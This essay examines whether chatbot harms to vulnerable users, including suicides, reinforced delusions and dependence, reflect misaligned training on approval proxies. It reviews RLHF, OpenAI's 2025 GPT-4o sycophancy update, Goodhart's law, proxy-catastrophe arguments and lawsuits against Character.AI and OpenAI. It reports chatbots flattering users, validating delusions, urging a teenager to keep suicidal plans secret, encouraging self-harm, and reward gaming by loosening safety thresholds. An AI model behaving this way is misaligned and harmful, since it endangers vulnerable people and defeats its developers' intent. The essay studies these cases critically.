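# Chatbot Harms to Vulnerable Users as Evidence about Misaligned AI Training

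## The harms, the training, and the question they raise

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week. Since 2023, families, doctors and journalists have linked some chatbots to suicides, self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, and families have sued several of the companies that make them.

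Writers also cite the harms in an older argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some consider them a small instance of the failure behind that argument, in which training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want and the system delivers the stand-in (the proxy reading). Others blame product decisions and weak safeguards, and see a familiar consumer problem from which we can learn little about catastrophe (the consumer-safety reading). Which reading is right depends a good deal on how companies build chatbots, and on where in that process users' approval can do damage.

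### What people have reported

The reports describe three overlapping kinds of harm: suicide and self-harm, false beliefs that a chatbot reinforced, and dependence on a chatbot at the expense of other relationships. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides its safety work into similar categories in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some cases involve companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters. Transformer, a publication on AI, listed several in 2025: a Replika user who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 and who, court records show, believed his chatbot was an angel; a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation about the climate crisis on the app Chai; and a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer, whose mother sued Character.AI and Google over his death. Other cases involve general-purpose assistant chatbots,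 which people use for homework or office work and sometimes for comfort. After more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, one user came to think he had found a world-changing formula. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) covers a suit that accuses Google's Gemini of helping a 13-year-old girl plan suicide. The plaintiffs' accounts of how the chatbots brought about these harms are so far only allegations.

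### How companies make a chatbot

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, websites and forums. They call this stage, which doesn't involve human approval, pretraining, and they call its product the base model. The network learns from whatever the text contains, including romances, conspiracy threads and many stories about machines that become conscious.

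*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain account of how OpenAI trains a model after pretraining. Staff first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of those signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

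The classic source of such a signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater picks response A over response B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The score estimates what raters choose, which may differ from what is good for the person who later reads the reply. For example, *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the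 answers are accurate.

When a company trains on user feedback, the chatbot can be rewarded for pleasing its users as well as paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the attractions: the data cost nothing, user satisfaction lines up with commercial interests, and the chatbot can adapt to each user's tastes. The drawback is that users, unlike paid raters, are judging replies to their own troubles, often within seconds of reading them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused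 too much on short-term feedback".

Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, can shape a model even without training. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version people use more selects for engagement, even if no reward signal includes it. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the effects of such selection can accumulate. OpenAI denies that engagement is its aim, and wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

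Finally, a company can change some parts of a chatbot overnight. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. During the faulty GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's prompt contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe"; three days later it contained a warning against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces both versions. Companies can also change product features such as voices, personas and memory of earlier chats. OpenAI has seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. These factors make it harder to blame training, since a chatbot may flatter users because reinforcement learning rewarded flattery or because its system prompt encouraged it.

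### Terms

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants, such as a thumbs-up for whether a reply helped the user. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they close will get short calls and unsolved problems.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form appears depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a huge amount. If huge overstatements are common enough, a hard search for high scores finds mostly overstatements. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption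 that the error is independent of the goal and found that the nature of the effect stays the same when both have light tails. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises an older taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, which includes an "extremal" failure, in which the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. A thumbs-up might fail this way if it is fairly reliable for most people on most days but badly wrong for someone in a crisis.

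Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of truth or the user's interest. For example, a model may answer a medical question correctly, then drop the answer when the user objects. SycEval, a benchmark that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, recorded that kind of retreat at a rate of 14.66%. The rate varies with the subject. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. Users can rarely check the answers on these topics and may badly want a particular one. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) attributes sycophancy to how companies design and train these systems. That is probably true, but design and training are different causes, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing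 them.

Delusion reinforcement means that a chatbot affirms or elaborates a user's false fixed beliefs. The press prefers the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. It also fits the cases poorly, because patients mostly have delusions and seldom have hallucinations or disordered thought, as Au Yeung and colleagues note. The usual themes are a spiritual mission, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the chatbot returns. Most cases start with everyday use and develop gradually. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that one group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases. These cases do not establish that chatbots cause delusions, and Au Yeung and colleagues call the causal claim unproven.

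Misalignment is the broadest of these terms. A system is misaligned when it pursues or produces outcomes its developers did not intend, because training instilled something other than the intended aim. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine power grid software that is rewarded for preventing outages and lowers the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

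### From proxies to catastrophe

The proxy argument for AI catastrophe runs roughly as follows.

1. People want more than anyone can write down, so developers train AI systems on a proxy that captures part of it.
2. Training favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that raises the score and serves nobody.
3. While systems are weak the damage stays small, and developers can usually adjust the proxy once they notice.
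4. A more capable system can find more ways to raise the score, and the highest-scoring outcomes may look nothing like what people had in mind.
5. At some level of capability one of those outcomes is a disaster that nobody can reverse, and an adjustment comes too late.

Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this. Their baseline is a policy that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They call performance catastrophic when it drops below a threshold set no higher than that baseline. They show that a highly capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify. It must identify many because any particular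 one will probably be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives little or no information about the value of others, except within groups of similar outcomes. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence, and limiting its capability removes the danger.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an earlier model and gives conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete proxy drives overall welfare arbitrarily low. But people do better in this model if they can keep updating the proxy during optimisation.

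Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that "you don't get what you train for." In their view, training gives a system drives that are only loosely tied to the training target, so a better target would not necessarily help. If they are right, the chatbot harms need not come from training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### What must hold for the harms to count

The harms can be an instance of the proxy argument only if a company optimised a proxy, meaning that some measure of approval or engagement entered the reward or the choice between versions. OpenAI has admitted this for one update of one model, but that admission doesn't cover most of the products or dates in the reported cases.

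The optimisation must also have caused the harmful behaviour. A company may train a chatbot on approval, and the chatbot may later reinforce a user's delusion, without the first causing the second. If the training was the cause, the same model trained without the approval signal should behave better, and ideally someone has compared the two.

Whether these harms are evidence of misaligned training depends partly on what the companies intended. If executives wanted users to become attached and users did, the system did as its makers asked, and the fault lies with the makers. Nobody supposes that a company wanted its customers to die, so asking whether anyone intended the deaths settles very little. It is more useful to ask whether the company intended the flattery, constant availability and declarations of love that led to them. A company might have intended some of these and been appalled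 by others.

Finally, the behaviour must have resisted correction, meaning that developers tried in good faith to remove it and found that it persisted or came back. The chatbot need not have fought them. Marklund and colleagues grant that most known cases of systems gaming their reward are benign and that designers can typically patch any single failure once they have identified it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect companies to suppress this problem eventually, but say that doing so would leave its source untouched. They may be right, but if a failed fix counts as resistance and a successful one is dismissed as a patch, no result could count as evidence against their view.

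Their own version leans mainly on these last two conditions, and could survive a finding that no approval signal was involved.

### Other explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that chatbots are imitating fiction. A base model is trained on a great deal of it, and a user who writes about secret technologies or an awakening machine supplies the opening of a familiar kind of story. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes participants who "discovered" fantastical technologies together with their chatbots. Similarly, OpenAI has acknowledged that if a user claims he can drive around the clock because he is invincible, ChatGPT might take the claim as play, explore it out of apparent curiosity and so reinforce it. If imitation were the full explanation, models never trained on an approval signal would behave the same way.

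Safeguards may instead work at first and then wear off. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so a chatbot that first points to a hotline might, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DelusionEval*, using real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They had newer models write the next reply at each point. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages. An extra 100 messages also raised delusional replies by about four percentage points but had no measurable effect on sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long chats do harm simply because flattery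 builds up. As recently as May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI called risk that emerges only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

Plaintiffs tend to attribute the chatbots' behaviour to deliberate design. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition. A line in a strategy paper does not establish a training target, but more evidence of this kind, if it exists, would refute the claim that nobody intended the behaviour.

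Skipped testing is a more mundane explanation, and it is compatible with any of the others. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy when it shipped the April 2025 update. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because trial users liked it. Its checks for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania were still new in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Poor testing can explain why the behaviour reached the public, but not why it arose. Still, a fault that an ordinary test would have caught is weak evidence for a kind of failure that is supposed to be hard to detect.

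Lastly, the users may have been ill already. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that around 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, and that ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users in August 2025. If those users are typical, about six million of them would have an episode at some point even without a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who knows what flattery does to fragile friends, and flatters them anyway, behaves badly whether or not they would have broken down without him. This defends the claim that the chatbot behaved badly, but does not show how much harm its behaviour caused. The users' histories matter a great deal for judging that. Some families say there was no prior illness. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose death is the subject of one of the October 2026 suits, told LBCI that he had no history of mental health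 problems and that a police investigation found none (*Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). A prior vulnerability and the chatbot can also act together. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) favours a stress-vulnerability account, in which the chatbot acts on an existing susceptibility and turns an odd but harmless idea into one that the person holds more firmly and thinks about more.

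## The court cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Whether the users were already ill is also one of the main disputes in court. Families have been suing chatbot companies over deaths and delusions since October 2024, and as of early December 2026 no judge or jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of them. The court papers are still useful because they contain long extracts from private conversations and the companies' replies to specific accusations. But lawyers wrote most of these papers to win their cases, and how much a reader can rely on a document depends on the stage of the case it comes from.

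### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023 and grew attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court. Google had recently licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, considers it one of the first of its kind.

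Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass for people, that the chatbot had drawn her son into sexual role-play, and that the app lacked adequate protection for children. By her account, the character asked him in their last exchange to come home to her. A complaint gives only one side's account. Plaintiffs need some basis for their claims, but nobody has cross-examined them, and they choose which messages to quote. The quotations are usually the strongest part, since a company that holds the full log can expose an invented one. The explanation of why the chatbot wrote those messages is much weaker. A character in a romance would ask her lover to come home whether or not anyone had trained the model for engagement, so even an accurate quotation doesn't show whether that training or the imitation of fiction produced it.

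Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Judges had used similar reasoning to reject earlier suits that blamed songs and games for suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech.

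Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to goods, not to services or ideas. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

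Conway's ruling assumed the alleged facts were true, so it isn't evidence about Setzer's death. It matters because it distinguishes the design of the product from what its characters say. A missing age check is part of the design, while a particular sentence from a fictional character probably isn't. Training that makes a model flatter people is presumably a design choice, but it affects only the words the model produces, so Conway's distinction doesn't settle how a court should treat it.

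Two families in Texas also sued in December 2024, alleging that the app's chatbots had encouraged a 17-year-old with autism to harm himself, had suggested that killing one's parents was an understandable response to limits on screen time, and had exposed a young girl to sexual content. In Colorado, the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleged that she had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone before she died.

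In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose, to avoid an expensive and humiliating trial, or to keep its documents out of court, and outsiders can't tell which. The settlement therefore doesn't prove that the app was defective or that it caused a death. It also ended the case that was furthest along before any jury had weighed the evidence.

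### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), says his conversations moved over a few months from chemistry questions to grief, meaninglessness and suicide. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the matter between them. It also allegedly gave him information about methods.

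The Raines allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation system, software that scores messages for dangerous content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, and the chats eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. His parents say that no flag ever ended a conversation, although ChatGPT will refuse and stop when someone asks for copyrighted song lyrics.

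The scores may be the family's reconstruction from the chat history rather than a record of what OpenAI saw at the time, since the family sued before OpenAI had to hand over any files and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers. The 1,275 mentions presumably include messages that pointed Adam to a suicide hotline. The parents also report that the last photograph he sent, shortly before his death, scored 0% for risk of self-harm, which is better evidence that OpenAI's detection was bad than that OpenAI knew and carried on.

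The parents blame five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: memory of personal details, which OpenAI switched on by default; human-like expressions of empathy; sycophancy; replies that invite another reply; and availability at any hour. They also blame the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to assume good intentions and not ask users what they meant.

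OpenAI chose to turn memory on by default, which required no reinforcement learning. Training on approval or engagement could, however, have produced ChatGPT's sycophancy and its invitations to keep talking. The Raines cite those repeated invitations as evidence that OpenAI put session length ahead of safety. But a model that had only learned to imitate a sympathetic listener would also offer to keep talking.

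The complaint's best evidence about training is OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had drifted towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. But that admission concerned the faulty update of April 2025, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Adam died. The update is the only case in which OpenAI has conceded that training on user feedback went wrong, and it cannot explain his death. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may have had a milder form of the same fault, but the complaint doesn't establish that.

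In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on suicide in two steps. Its 2022 guidelines had called for a refusal. In May 2024, just before GPT-4o's release, the company allegedly instructed its models to stay in such conversations and not to change the subject. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and asked only for care. The amendment changed the family's accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT was roughly following its written rules when it kept Adam talking. That would be very bad for OpenAI, but it would also weaken the case as an example of misaligned training, since the fault would lie in the instructions.

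In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It said that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used the product. It also blamed misuse, citing terms that require parental consent for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

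Much of this is compatible with the complaint. The Raines concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory, and they quote Adam telling it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides therefore seem to agree that he was already at risk, that ChatGPT referred him to help, and that it kept talking to him. This pattern would fit safeguards that weaken over long conversations, a fault OpenAI had described that August. The two sides disagree about whether he would have lived without the chatbot, which a chat log can't show. The misuse defence may help OpenAI legally, but it doesn't explain why the model answered as it did. A company should also expect some distressed teenagers to ignore its terms of use.

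### Seven more suits and a joint proceeding

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joe Ceccanti, 48; and Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers give as 26 in one place and 32 in another. Three survivors sued over delusions: Jacob Irwin, 30; Hannah Madden, 32; and Allan Brooks, 48, who believed he had found a world-changing formula.

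The lawyers then petitioned to have these seven cases and the Raines' case handled together. Their petition, published alongside the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists the five features from the Raine complaint in nearly identical words. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped to write that complaint too. The lawyers attribute an "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Adam Raine, whose parents' complaint is about dependence and suicide. On its website, Tech Justice Law calls Shamblin's death a foreseeable consequence of "deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale", and it uses the same sentence for Lacey and Enneking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog, describes the petition as a "partisan presentation". The eight chat histories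 are separate pieces of evidence, but the complaints share the lawyers' explanation of them, so neither the number of complaints nor their agreement is further evidence for it.

Ceccanti's case is more informative. Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes him as one of ChatGPT's earliest users, who had no trouble with it until GPT-4o arrived. Shamblin's parents also blame the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review of the claims by the law firm McGuireWoods. A change in the same person after a change of model suggests that the model contributed, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4o differed from its predecessors in several ways and other things in the person's life may have changed over the same months. All eight cases involve GPT-4o and, according to the petition, harms in or after April 2025. GPT-4o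 may have been unusually dangerous, or it may have been the version most people were using.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and coordinated twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination puts one judge in charge of evidence-gathering and pretrial motions, without any finding on whether the claims are true. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and a bank acting for another victim's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file new challenges to the complaints or motions to force disclosure.

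### The Soelberg suits

The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's own estate brought a second suit in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that there were computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

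In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it duplicated the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes him distinguishing whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death from whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. The ruling was procedural and did not find the claims credible, though headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) might give that impression.

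These two suits contain some of the starkest allegations of delusion reinforcement. They also show how hard it is to discount a user's history. Lawyers for Soelberg's own estate mention his divorce and struggle with alcohol, and describe a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". They still claim that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT. A jury may accept that on the balance of probabilities, but nobody can observe what Soelberg would have done without the chatbot.

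### The suits of 2026

During 2026 the suits spread to harms other than suicide and delusion. In April a woman who feared her former boyfriend sued OpenAI. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) sets out her claims, which include negligent entrustment, a claim plaintiffs more often bring against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

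Later that month seven families sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as Field reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (2026). The attacker had killed eight people in February 2026. By November there were 41 such suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), and the plaintiffs included the government of British Columbia and the local school district. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

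Other plaintiffs make claims closer to those of 2025. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*), and a Canadian mother blames ChatGPT for her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege instead that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

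The growing number of suits is therefore weaker evidence about training than it might seem. The plaintiffs in the Canadian cases object mainly to what OpenAI's staff did after a warning. The epilepsy case concerns dangerous medical advice, which a model can give by mistake without being sycophantic.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Four come from individuals or families: James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law says Hill wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. It says both became psychotic over several months and are now recovering.

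Habib's case is hard to explain by sycophancy. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If ChatGPT introduced a bleak philosophy to a contented boy, it was doing something other than agreeing with him, perhaps holding his interest or developing a theme as a novelist might. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count shows how persistent the theme was, but we would need to know who raised it first, and what Habib had said before, to tell whether ChatGPT led him to it.

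The other eight complaints came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states coordinated their suits, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement.

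The attorneys general also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of them. In November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair-competition law over agents that had escaped human control (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). A state can reasonably put a flattering chatbot and a runaway agent in the same lawsuit because it can accuse the company of false assurances about the safety of both, but that doesn't mean the same fault in training produced both.

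### Product, service or speech

OpenAI has since made arguments much like those that failed to end Garcia's case. In November 2026 it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a fixed, tangible product, and that neither the company nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect third parties. In a Florida case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI filed a motion arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss them again the day before Thanksgiving (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims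 Still Fail*, 2026).

The description of ChatGPT as a changing service is partly true, since OpenAI can alter the model or its system prompt overnight. But that doesn't obviously make the company less responsible, because a manufacturer who can repair every unit at once has more control over a defect than one who must recall cars. The speech argument is harder to dismiss. Most of the alleged harm came through words, and a rule that made companies liable whenever words persuaded someone to do something terrible would also threaten authors and search engines. Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas avoids the most serious part of this problem, but her ruling does not bind judges in California.

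None of these cases was close to a verdict in early December 2026. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia. In the coordinated California cases, no trial date or ruling on whether the complaints were legally sufficient had been publicly reported.

### What the plaintiffs blame

Plaintiffs in these suits blame optimisation for engagement, deliberate design, skipped testing and failure to warn, often all in one complaint. Only optimisation for engagement bears directly on the proxy reading, and plaintiffs tend to merge two claims about it. One is that OpenAI trained or selected models on some measure of use or approval, and that this led the models to raise that measure in harmful ways. The other is that people at OpenAI chose features that would hook users. Tech Justice Law could mean either when it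 describes ChatGPT as "designed to maximize engagement". Only the first claim would support the proxy reading, though a jury may never need to separate the two.

Plaintiffs have a legal reason to stress deliberate design. The Raines call their son's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and ask for punitive damages, which under California law require malice, oppression or fraud. Evidence that executives knew the danger and went ahead anyway would support that request better than evidence that the training surprised engineers. The allegation may still be true, but we should expect plaintiffs to allege intent wherever the facts allow, so we can't infer much from the fact that they do. The Raines' negligence claims could still succeed if the harm came from an accident of training, provided OpenAI should have foreseen it.

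The allegations about testing are more specific, and documents could confirm or refute them fairly easily. The Raines say that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present a new model, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They also point to a later OpenAI document, which suggests that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. If so, OpenAI could have found much of the problem by testing the model the way people use it. Common Dreams reports a similar allegation in the suit over the 13-year-old who used Gemini. The lawyers bringing it say that Google executives knew the company's December 2025 model was the most dangerous yet and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. Google replied that it has long shown hotline information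 in search and has built the same protection into its AI features.

Failure-to-warn claims concern what companies told the public, not how the models came to behave as they did. The Raines say OpenAI never warned parents about emotional dependence, although Altman had acknowledged that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist and added that "we haven't figured that out yet". The attorneys general's central charge is also a failure to warn. Proving either claim would support the consumer-safety reading but would be compatible with almost any account of the model's training.

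Even a verdict might leave the question about training open. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test requires showing how the behaviour got into the model, so the Raines could win on every count without anyone deciding whether users' approval had shaped the replies their son received.

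### What internal documents could add

The most useful records are probably in the companies' own files. They include the reward signals used to train each version of GPT-4o and their weights, A/B test results, and the reasons staff gave for releasing one version over another. The best evidence would be an internal comparison of the same model trained with and without users' ratings. Emails could show whether staff wanted users to become attached or were alarmed when they did. Plaintiffs can demand such material in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. In the petition to coordinate the California cases, the lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts and to collect terabytes of documents.

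The cases have so far made public mostly conversations. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, and an unredacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. Oberoi reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026) that the complaint describes chats from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, and the company had added safeguards in the meantime. The chats are damaging and make the allegations far more concrete than a summary could. Like the Raine logs, though, they record what the chatbots wrote, and the reasons have to be inferred.

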